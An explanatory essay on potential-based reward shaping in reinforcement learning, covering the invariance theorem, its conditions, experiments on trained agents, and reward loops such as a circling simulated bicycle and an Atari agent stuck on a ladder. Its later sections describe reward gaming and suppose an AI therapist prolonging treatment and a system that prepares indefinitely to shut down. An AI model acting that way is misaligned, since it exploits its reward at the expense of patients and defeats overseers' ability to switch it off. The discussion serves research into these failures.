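# Whether potential-based reward shaping leaves a trained agent's values unchanged

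## Reward shaping, the invariance theorem and what it means for an agent to value something

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that a designer attaches to what happens. Reward is often rare. A robot that has to reach a target across a room may earn a reward only on arrival, and if it begins by moving at random, it may almost never arrive. Designers therefore often add a second, more frequent reward during training, such as a small bonus for every step that brings the robot closer to the target. This is called reward shaping. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described building up complex behaviour in animals from simple pieces.

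The designer wanted a robot that reaches the target but mostly rewarded it for approaching. Approaching usually leads to reaching the target, but a robot can also collect reward by repeatedly approaching and backing away. In 1999 three computer scientists proved that one form of shaping never changes which behaviour is best. It is less clear whether such shaping also leaves unchanged what the trained robot comes to value, since training seldom finds the best behaviour and people use robots in places that differ from where they were trained.

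### Policies, returns and values

The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has states s, actions a, dynamics, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For the robot, the state could be its position and the actions could be single steps in different directions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

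A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards multiplied by higher powers of γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step late and 0.81 if it comes two steps late.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines three further quantities. The value function V(s) of a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows that policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than the policy's average. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. There can be several optimal policies, but they all share the same values, written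 V\* and Q\*. These satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards. The proof below relies on the fact that only the optimal Q-values solve this equation.

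Reward shaping replaces the task reward R with R + F, where F is the added reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the agent trains on R + F while its designers still judge it by R. If F is chosen carelessly, the agent can do well on R + F but badly on R. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly rather than try to win. A simulated bicycle from 1998 rode in circles for a similar reason.

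Suppose a robot is in a corridor, two steps from its target, with γ = 0.9 and a task reward of 1 on arrival. The robot also gets a bonus of 1 for every step closer and nothing for stepping back. Walking straight to the target gives a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Pacing forever between the starting position and the one next to the target gives 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + ... ≈ 5.3, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the target.

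### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy alone. Their answer begins with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state and is usually a guess at how promising the state is. The added reward is then the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

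Under potential-based shaping, the agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. The sufficiency half of the theorem is that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential function, whether or not it is a good guess. The necessity half is that no other form of F has this property in every task. *Reward Shaping* credits the operations researcher Evan Porteus with a 1975 result similar to the sufficiency half.

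The proof of sufficiency takes a few lines, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, sets out step by step. Start from the Bellman equation for the original task and subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ] − Φ(s)

Now add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again. Because Φ(s′) does not depend on the next action a′, the part to take away can go inside the maximum:

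Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are exactly F. If Q̂(s, a) is shorthand for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line reads:

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Only the optimal Q-values of that task solve it, so Q̂ must be those values. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and the action that was best before is still the best.

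The necessity half of the theorem is that if F is not a discounted difference of potentials, there is some task in which every policy that is optimal after shaping is suboptimal in the original. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that for any such F there are two routes from the same state along which F adds up to different totals. Suppose the total is 2 higher on route A than on route B. One can then choose dynamics and a task reward R so that the agent has to take one of these routes and R favours B by 1. B is optimal under R, but A is better by 1 under R + F, so every optimal policy in the shaped task takes A.

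This half of the theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that every other bonus does harm. A designer who knows the dynamics exactly may find another bonus that is safe under them. The 1999 proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so that even a jump from one end of the room to the other is possible. Jenner and colleagues weakened this assumption. Their version still holds when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, provided that the remaining ones could let the agent control which neighbouring state it enters.

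### What holds for every policy

The same relation between original and shaped values holds away from the optimum. For any policy at all, including a bad one, its Q-values and values in the shaped task (written with a prime) are:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)  and  V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

This is much stronger than a result about optimal policies alone. Shaping lowers both a policy's value and the optimal value at state s by Φ(s), so the gap between them stays the same. An agent that comes within 0.01 units of reward of the optimum under R + F is therefore equally close under R.

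Potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking of policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) ranks policies by their expected return from the starting states. Shaping subtracts the same constant, the average potential of the starting states, from every policy's expected return, so their order does not change.

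Potential-based shaping does not change advantages. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that the shift cancels, because the advantage is Q − V and both terms shift by Φ(s). This matters in practice because many training methods adjust a policy according to advantages. It also extends the guarantee to some imperfect agents. Skalse and colleagues define a Boltzmann-rational policy, which takes better actions more often but does not always take the best one. Its action probabilities depend only on the optimal advantages, so shaping leaves the policy unchanged.

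A second derivation, which follows the rewards along a path, makes the reason for all this easier to see. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the added rewards for an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third, and so on down the line. After N steps the sum has collapsed, or telescoped, to:

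γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel out. The starting state does not depend on the policy, and if Φ is bounded and the task goes on indefinitely, the first term approaches zero.

The robot in the corridor can serve as a check. Let Φ be minus the distance to the target, so that Φ = −2 at the start and 0 at the target. The first step forward now earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, the last step earns 1, and a step back from distance 1 to distance 2 earns −0.8. Walking straight there adds 1.1 + 0.9 = 2 to the return. Walking forward, back, and then forward twice adds 1.1 − 0.72 + 0.891 + 0.729, which is also 2, and so does pacing forever. A single loop can still add to the return (one round of pacing adds 0.38), and Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a cycle earns no shaping reward. But no route earns more shaping reward in total than another,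 so the task reward determines which route is best. It contributes 0.9 for the direct walk, 0.729 for the detour and 0 for pacing.

### The conditions

The telescoping sum also shows that the guarantee can fail if the agent discounts its rewards by a factor β that differs from the γ in F. The middle terms then no longer cancel, and each state visited adds a term proportional to (γ − β)Φ(s). The agent therefore gains or loses reward merely for spending time in states with a high potential.

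The residue can be large. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) calculates it for an agent with γ = 0.99, a potential that runs from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and a limit of 324 steps. When the shaping rewards are added up without discounting, the residue is 3.24 for an agent that never leaves the start and about 0.1 for one that reaches the goal in 20 steps. The discounted total in the theorem does not have this problem, but the undiscounted amounts matter in training software, which often handles sums over short stretches or rescales rewards by their recent size.

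Another condition concerns how an episode, or single run of a task, ends. If the episode stops after N steps, the total shaped reward still includes the term γ^N Φ(s_N), which depends on the agent's final state. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1000. In the shaped task, entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1000γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent does best to choose the second, even though it has no task reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. His earlier idea of giving no shaping reward on the final step did not work, because the potential of the state just before the final one can distort the agent's choice in the same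 way.

Finally, the potential must either stay fixed during training or change in a controlled way. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that a changing potential keeps the guarantee if each step computes Φ(s) with the potential at the time the agent leaves s, and Φ(s′) with the potential at the time it arrives at s′. The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. Many systems store old experience and learn from it again, and Bahrpeyma cautions that the 2012 theorem does not cover them if they recompute the shaping rewards with a newer potential.

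The theorem's assumption that the policy has access to the full state is less restrictive than it looks. Real robots rarely have that access, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the telescoping sum holds for every path, whatever information the agent used to choose it. Shaping therefore also preserves the ranking among policies that act on partial information and, by the same reasoning, among those that a particular neural network can represent.

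### Two levels of invariance

The theorem guarantees that the set of optimal policies is the same with and without the added reward, which can be called optimum-level invariance. A designer who worries about side effects would want training to produce the same agent with and without the added reward, which can be called training-level invariance. The theorem does not guarantee this. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes the guarantee as "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement", and notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

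The gap exists because a trained agent depends on more than the task and its reward. Optimal policies, rankings and advantages depend only on those two, so one can prove that they stay the same when the reward changes in a certain way. A trained agent also depends on its learning algorithm, its starting point and the experiences it happened to gather, and the shaping reward influences those experiences from the first step. The usual purpose of shaping is to change the course of learning. For a simple learner that keeps a table of Q-values, shaping amounts to a change in the table's starting values.

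Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the gap directly. They trained agents in two small grid worlds of nine by nine squares, where the agent has to find the only opening in a line of wall or a line of lava and go on to a goal. Stepping into lava ends the run with no task reward. The agents had no memory and a view of either seven by seven or five by five squares. They learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that makes a policy more likely to repeat actions with a positive estimated advantage. Across 160 training runs only the reward differed. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and another used the length of the shortest walkable path, and the researchers tested all agents on the task reward alone. These are the results for the lava world with the larger view, with ten runs in each row:

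| Added reward | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early training episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest path | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |

The optimal policies are the same in all three rows, apart from a small error due to the time limit, but the agents clearly differ. The shortest-path potential led to faster learning than the straight-line one (p = 0.014). Its advantage over no shaping was borderline with this view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit over no shaping.

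The shaping reward helps explain the deaths in lava. Lava ends the run, so its potential has to be zero, while every square the agent can stand on has a negative potential. A step into lava therefore earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, with the straight-line potential, that reward is about 0.5, whereas the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only reaching the goal earns the task reward, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. Setting the potential to zero at the end of a run protects the optimum, but it also made the agent more likely to step into lava during training. The researchers had not preregistered a comparison of death rates.

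When the agent had the smaller view in the world with a wall and no lava, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential ended in loops and never learned the task, while all 10 unshaped runs learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the undiscounted residue, because episodes that timed out in the failed runs had collected more total reward than episodes that reached the goal. They shifted the potential so that standing still reduced the agent's reward, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

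The experiments used two very small environments and one configuration of one algorithm, and the training software rescaled rewards, so the mathematical results hold only approximately. The measurements may be a poor guide to how large such effects are elsewhere. But one clear case is enough to show that training on reward functions with the same optimal policies can produce different outcomes.

### Three senses of valuing

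Researchers often treat the reward function itself as a statement of goals. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* describes a designer who has to translate their own goals into goals for the agent, and it explicitly represents both as reward functions. On this convention, shaping leaves the agent's goals the same in every way that matters, because R and R + F, though different functions, belong to a family under which the same behaviour is optimal. But training on a reward function produces a policy, often together with a critic, which is a network trained to estimate the value function. Whatever the agent values has to show up in these, and there are at least three places to look.

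One sense of an agent's values is its behaviour in the environments it was trained in. In this sense, a robot values reaching a target if it reliably walks there rather than pacing up and down in front of it. The theorem implies that if training on the shaped reward succeeds, the resulting policy is also good at the original task, but it doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, as the looping agents show. When several policies are optimal, they all remain optimal under shaping, but the theorem doesn't determine which one training will find. For example, if the robot can pass a table equally well on the left or the right, a potential may bias its early exploration to the left, and it may keep going left from then on.

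An agent's values can also mean what it pursues out of distribution, in situations unlike those it met in training. Suppose the target stood under a lamp in every training room. "Go to the target" and "go to the lamp" are then the same behaviour and earn the same return. Shaping shifts both returns by the same amount, so comparing returns in those rooms can't distinguish the two goals. If the trained robot walks to the lamp in a new room where the target is elsewhere, this is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that earned reward in training but was not the intended one. The theorem holds under any dynamics, so a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward in the new room would head for the target. But the robot still uses the policy it learned in training, and the theorem doesn't cover how a policy extends to states that training never reached. It therefore neither implies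 nor rules out that shaping makes the lamp more attractive.

The last possible meaning of an agent's values is what its internal estimates rate highly, and the mathematics predicts that shaping changes the state values. In the corridor without shaping, a position one step from the target has an optimal value of 1 and a position two steps away has a value of 0.9. With the distance potential, those values become 2 and 2.9. An accurate critic would now rate the further position more highly because more shaping reward lies ahead of it, yet the best policy still walks to the target exactly as before. If the designer chose Φ = V\*, an accurate critic would rate every state at zero. Shaping leaves the advantages unchanged, however. From one step away, moving forward beats moving back by 0.19 under either reward. Whether shaping has altered the agent's values in this sense therefore depends on which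 estimate one reads and how accurate the estimates are. The theorem determines the correct values, but a real critic only approximates them, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that V − Φ may be harder to learn than V when the agent can see only a small part of the map on which Φ depends.

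## Bonuses that can be collected repeatedly: a simulated bicycle and an Atari ladder

A reward loop is a cycle of states that yields net added reward each time an agent completes it. For example, a robot might pace back and forth in front of its target to collect a bonus for each approach. Potential-based shaping prevents such loops from changing which policy is best. Simpler bonuses often fail to prevent this, and some agents trained with them have repeated loops instead of doing their task.

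### Agents that went round in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. They used Sarsa(λ), which estimates Q-values and, when a reward or penalty arrives, adjusts the estimates for the actions that led up to it.

Even balancing was difficult. Randløv (1998) describes that part of the work in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), an article in a Danish physics magazine. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of the lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In one run,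 the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds. An agent that falls this often has almost no chance of reaching a target a kilometre away by accident, so the researchers added a reward along the way.

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the target and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The lecture slides on Ng and colleagues quote Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that such behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

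A bicycle riding in a circle of radius r gets about 2r closer to a distant target during half of each lap and 2r further away during the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for distance lost, a lap at the observed radius of 20 to 50 metres earns the same reward as riding 40 to 100 metres straight towards the target. After 10 to 25 laps, the agent has collected as much approach reward as it would get from riding all the way to the target, and it can keep circling to collect more.

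Several later papers place the circles near the target, but the bicycle stayed almost a kilometre away. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes the bicycle as earning reward for moving near the target without reaching it. The difference matters for anyone who wants to infer values from behaviour, because a bicycle that circles its target looks as if it likes being there.

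Forbes and colleagues also retell a case from the 1999 paper on the invariance theorem, in which a soccer-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. The loop has only two states, touching and not touching, and the robot can earn the reward again each time it breaks contact.

Recent systems still run into this problem. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small grid worlds. In one world, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. One generated function gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time. But when the language model could revise its code after short trial runs, agents solved the same task 97.6% of the time on average, compared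 with 2.3% without any shaping. These revised bonuses did not have to be potential-based either, so a bonus can work without the guarantee. The outcome depends on how much reward the agent gets from repeating a loop compared with finishing the task.

### What a loop earns

The lecture slides on Ng and colleagues include an example of a corridor of four squares with a goal beyond the right-hand end. Each step between squares gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. There is no discounting, so the return is the sum of the rewards. Walking straight from the leftmost square to the goal gives a return of −3 + 100 = 97.

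Now suppose the designer adds 3 for every step to the right. A step right then earns 2 and a step left still loses 1, so stepping right and then left returns the agent to where it started with a net reward of 1. The direct walk earns 106, so 107 of these round trips earn more without reaching the goal. No policy that eventually enters the goal can be optimal under this reward, because one more round trip beforehand would always earn 1 more.

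The repair is to give the four squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9 as well. A step right still earns a bonus of 3, but a step left now costs an extra 3:

| Added reward | Step right | Step left | Right, then left | Direct walk | Walk with one detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 | 95 |
| 3 for each step right | 2 | −1 | +1 | 106 | 107 |
| Change in potential | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 | 104 |

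With potential-based shaping, a round trip loses 2, the same as without shaping. The direct walk and the detour both gain 9 from shaping, so the direct walk stays ahead by 2. Randløv and Alstrøm had left the penalty for going back out of their first experiments.

A bonus without this charge can still be harmless. If the bonus for a step right is b, a round trip earns b − 2, so if b is below 2, looping loses reward and the direct walk is still best. Discounting can also keep the direct walk best, because a loop's reward accumulates slowly. With the bonus of 3 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent on the last square gets 100 for entering the goal and only about 49 for pacing back and forth forever. The loop wins only if the discount factor is above roughly 0.995. A designer who relies on such margins has to know the step penalty, the reward at the goal and how much the agent discounts future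 reward, none of which matter with a potential.

Ng and colleagues trace several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that are not potential-based, and they show how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals. For the soccer robot, one could set the potential to 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise, so that breaking contact takes away the reward gained by making it. In one of their experiments, an agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state records how many flags it has, and the potential rises with that number. The agent is therefore rewarded for each flag, but it cannot put a flag back and collect it again.

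Giving a bonus only once also prevents loops, but it does not give the full guarantee. Wang and colleagues point out that it can still change which route the agent prefers. If the corridor had a side room with a one-time bonus of 5, and the detour reduced the agent's reward by 4, the agent would do best to visit the room first, whether or not the visit helped it reach the goal.

### Mistaking means for ends

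Designers can check a handwritten bonus for loops, but a reward function learned from people is harder to check, since people may approve of a step because of what it leads to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream. They call health a terminal goal, something Alice wants for itself, and eating vegetables an instrumental goal, a means to it.

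They study what happens when a proxy reward r̂, which the agent trains on in place of the true reward r, contains some of each. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run instead of its discounted return. The value V\*(s) is then the expected total, from state s onwards under the best policy, of each reward minus the best possible average. The proxy conflates reward and value if

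c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V\*(s)

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants are there because rescaling a reward or adding the same amount everywhere does not change which policies are better. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy treats the value of a state as if it were the reward for being there.

Their example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and from the stepping stone it can reach the goal, which has a large reward M. It has two actions:

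- "Move" takes the agent from the common state to the stepping stone with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the stepping stone it always leads to the goal.
- "Stay" keeps the agent in the common state or on the stepping stone.

The agent always returns to the common state on the step after it reaches the goal. The best policy is to move every time, and the worst is to move to the stepping stone and stay there, which gives an average reward of −1.

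Theorem 1 is about proxies whose degree of conflation never falls below some fixed positive level, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1, the lowest possible.

For a numerical case, take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Only differences in value matter, so one can set the value of the common state to 0. With β = 0.05, the states then have these rewards and values:

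| State | True reward r | Value V\* | Proxy 0.95 r + 0.05 V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

The proxy still ranks the goal far above the stepping stone, but an agent that stays on the stepping stone earns 3.90 at every step. An agent that keeps going to the goal collects 3.90 + 99.95 once every 102 steps, or 1.02 per step. The best policy under the proxy therefore stops one step short of the goal, where its true reward averages −1 per step instead of 0.97.

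In this case any β above about 0.02 has the same effect. In the longer version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove the theorem for M above 9/β² and ε below β/3. For β = 0.05, M must exceed 3,600, so the failure can occur at much smaller values of M than the proof requires.

The result depends heavily on how hard it is to get back to the goal. If ε is 0.5 instead of 0.01, a full cycle takes only four steps on average, and β has to exceed about 0.58 before the agent prefers the stepping stone. Marklund and colleagues name two warning signs. One is states with a high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and the other is states with a high value but a low reward that it can visit freely. They proved the theorem only for the three-state example, but they expect the problem to extend to more complex environments with these features.

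### Adding a value and adding a change in value

Potential-based shaping can use the same information safely. Ng and colleagues suggested V\* as a good potential, which would make the added reward γV\*(s′) − V\*(s). The conflated proxy instead adds a multiple of V\*(s). In the three-state example, an agent that stands on the stepping stone for 1,000 steps would collect V\*(s) a thousand times, for a total of about 97,000 before weighting by β. With potential-based shaping in a task judged by average reward, γ is 1, so the added reward is zero at each of those steps because s′ and s are the same state. Going round the full cycle adds 97.06, then 1.97, then −99.03, which also sum to zero, so every policy keeps its true average reward.

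This shaping also makes mistakes visible at once, because under r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s) every correct action earns the best possible average, 0.97, and every mistake earns less. Moving on from the stepping stone earns −1 + 1.97 = 0.97, and staying there earns −1. Leaving the goal earns 100 − 99.03 = 0.97. Trying to leave the common state earns 0.01 × 97.06 = 0.97 on average, and staying there on purpose earns 0.

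With discounting, the equivalent reward is R + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s). Its average over the possible next states is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), the optimal advantage. This explains a contrast that Marklund and colleagues draw with 2024 work by Bradley Knox and colleagues. Using the optimal value as the reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour, while using the optimal advantage preserves the optimal policies.

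A learned reward only approximates the optimal advantage, and Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on such approximations did poorly in a set of episodic tasks. Errors in an estimated advantage need not cancel around a loop, whereas changes in a potential always do, even if the potential is wrong in every state. If the estimates for a step right and the step back add up to more than zero, the agent can again collect reward by pacing back and forth.

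### How people's choices can produce such a reward

In preference learning, people compare short clips of behaviour and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The usual method assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also look ahead, adding the value of the state in which the clip ends to that sum.

Suppose two clips start in the same state s₀ and last one step, one ending in s₁ and the other in s₁′. The person compares r(s₀) + V\*(s₁) with r(s₀) + V\*(s₁′). Since r(s₀) appears in both, the choice depends only on V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₁′). The program models the choice as depending on r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′). With enough data, the program matches the person's choices by making these two differences equal.

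If a chain of such comparisons links all the states, the differences are equal for every pair of states, so with unlimited data of this kind the learned reward is V\* plus a constant and β is 1 (Theorem 2). More comparisons do not correct the error, because it comes from the program's assumption about how people choose. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, an agent that optimises the learned reward stays on the stepping stone forever if M exceeds about 1.01, which is only slightly more than the penalty for getting to the goal (Theorem 3).

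The result assumes an idealised person who knows the value of every state. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a blend of reward and value, which according to the paper still leads to severe misalignment. Marklund and colleagues think real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly, but they expect people's anticipation of later rewards to heavily influence those learned rewards.

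Their main real example comes from a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The trained agent went to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows that the learned reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder.

Both warning signs are present. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can do it only once, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely. Conflation is therefore a good explanation, although the evidence is a recording of an agent's behaviour and its learned reward, and nobody has estimated β for it. Learned rewards can also go wrong in other ways. In *Private Eye*, an agent from the same study moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped at the suspect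 and missed. Marklund and colleagues suspect that the learned reward also gave credit for almost catching the suspect, which they regard as a separate error.

They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins with the patient resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then builds up to longer periods. A reward learned from therapists' choices might give credit for each short success. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so a system that maximised this reward could keep repeating the one-minute exercise. As with the ladder, the system can keep collecting reward only by stopping short of the intended outcome. Similarly, if people want a system to switch itself off and its reward gives credit for preparing to do so, it may earn more by preparing indefinitely.

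### Did the agents value the bonus?

The bicycle's circles earned reward during training, so they are not a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent carries a mistaken goal into a new situation. The fault was in the reward function, since even a perfect learner would have ridden in circles if the loop earned more than reaching the target. We can explain the behaviour by saying that the agent optimised the reward it was given, without supposing that it had adopted progress towards the target as a goal.

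A loop alone does not show that an agent has successfully optimised its reward. Some of the agents that Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained with a potential-based bonus also ended up in loops, although looping was not the best policy under their reward. Telling successful optimisation from failed learning requires calculating how much reward the loop yields. For the bicycle, the calculation suggests successful optimisation, because every lap added reward and the agent lost none on the ride back.

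Randløv describes an agent that controls a factory machine and acts to keep the temperature down. In her view, the agent does not care about the temperature itself, only about the penalty it has learned to expect when the temperature gets very high. By the same reasoning, riding towards the target mattered to the bicycle agent only as a source of reward.

This is a fair account of how the agent learns, but a less convincing one of what it wants once trained. A trained Sarsa agent usually takes the action with the highest stored Q-value, without using the reward. If the researchers had switched off both the bonus and the learning, the bicycle would have kept circling. With only the bonus switched off, the Q-values for circling would have fallen and the bicycle would probably have stopped circling in time. Stored Q-values are enough to explain both outcomes, so neither would show whether the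 agent had been pursuing reward or progress.

One could argue from evolution that a bonus can become a goal. Animals seem to have built-in desires for food and play, which serve reproduction only indirectly. A common explanation, mentioned by Marklund and colleagues, is that rewarding the means speeds up learning. The comparison is imperfect because an animal's internal rewards for eating continue throughout its life, while a shaping bonus usually stops when training ends. Any effect the bonus has after that depends on what the agent has learned from it.

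We cannot learn this from behaviour in training, just as we could not separate the target from the lamp above it in the earlier example. Suppose the agent in the corridor, trained with the bonus of 3 for each step right, paces between the two leftmost squares forever. It may be trying to take as many steps right as possible, to stand on the second square as often as it can, or to stay away from the goal. Because it has to take a step each time, pacing is an excellent way to do any of the three. Watching it for another million steps in the same corridor would not tell us which it is.

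Skalse and colleagues studied the general problem of inferring a reward function from data such as demonstrations or choices between trajectories. They found that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Shaping alone produces infinitely many such reward functions, one for each potential function. Inspecting the agent's Q-values during training would not reveal which description of its goal is right either, because they estimate the return under the training reward and so should be high for pacing in any case.

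Testing the agent in a new environment could distinguish these possibilities. If the corridor were bent into a ring with no goal, an agent that pursues steps to the right would circle in one direction, while an agent that wants to stand on the second square would keep pacing beside it. For the Atari agent, one could move the ladder away from the route to the key and see whether the agent still climbs it. These tests only work if the agent's learning carries over to the new situation. If it keeps a separate table entry for every state, it has no estimates for squares it has never visited, so its behavior there is little evidence of what it values.

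## A tabular Q-learner: shaping as a change of starting values

When an agent stores a separate number for every action in every state, one can work out exactly what potential-based shaping does to its training. The usual method for such an agent is Q-learning. The agent starts with a table of guesses at the Q-values, often all zero. Each time it takes an action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

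Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The reward plus the discounted highest entry for the next state is a new estimate of the action's value. The bracket is that estimate minus the old entry, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old entry.

Suppose a corridor has three squares and a goal beyond the third. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. If the table starts at zero, the first arrival at the goal raises the entry for stepping forward from the third square to 0.1 and changes nothing else. On the next run, the entry for stepping forward from the second square rises to only 0.009, so the goal's effect on the table spreads backwards slowly.

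### Two learners that make the same updates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two ways of speeding this up. One Q-learner, the shaped learner, starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in addition to the task reward on every step. The other, the preset learner, receives only the task reward, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry of Q₀ for state s. Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same experiences, they make exactly the same changes to their tables.

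The proof is by induction. At the start, each entry of the preset learner is higher than the shaped learner's by Φ(s). Suppose this is still true after some number of steps, and write Q for the shaped learner's table. On the next step the shaped learner's bracket is:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The preset learner has no shaping reward, but its entries include the potential:

r + γ max [ Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

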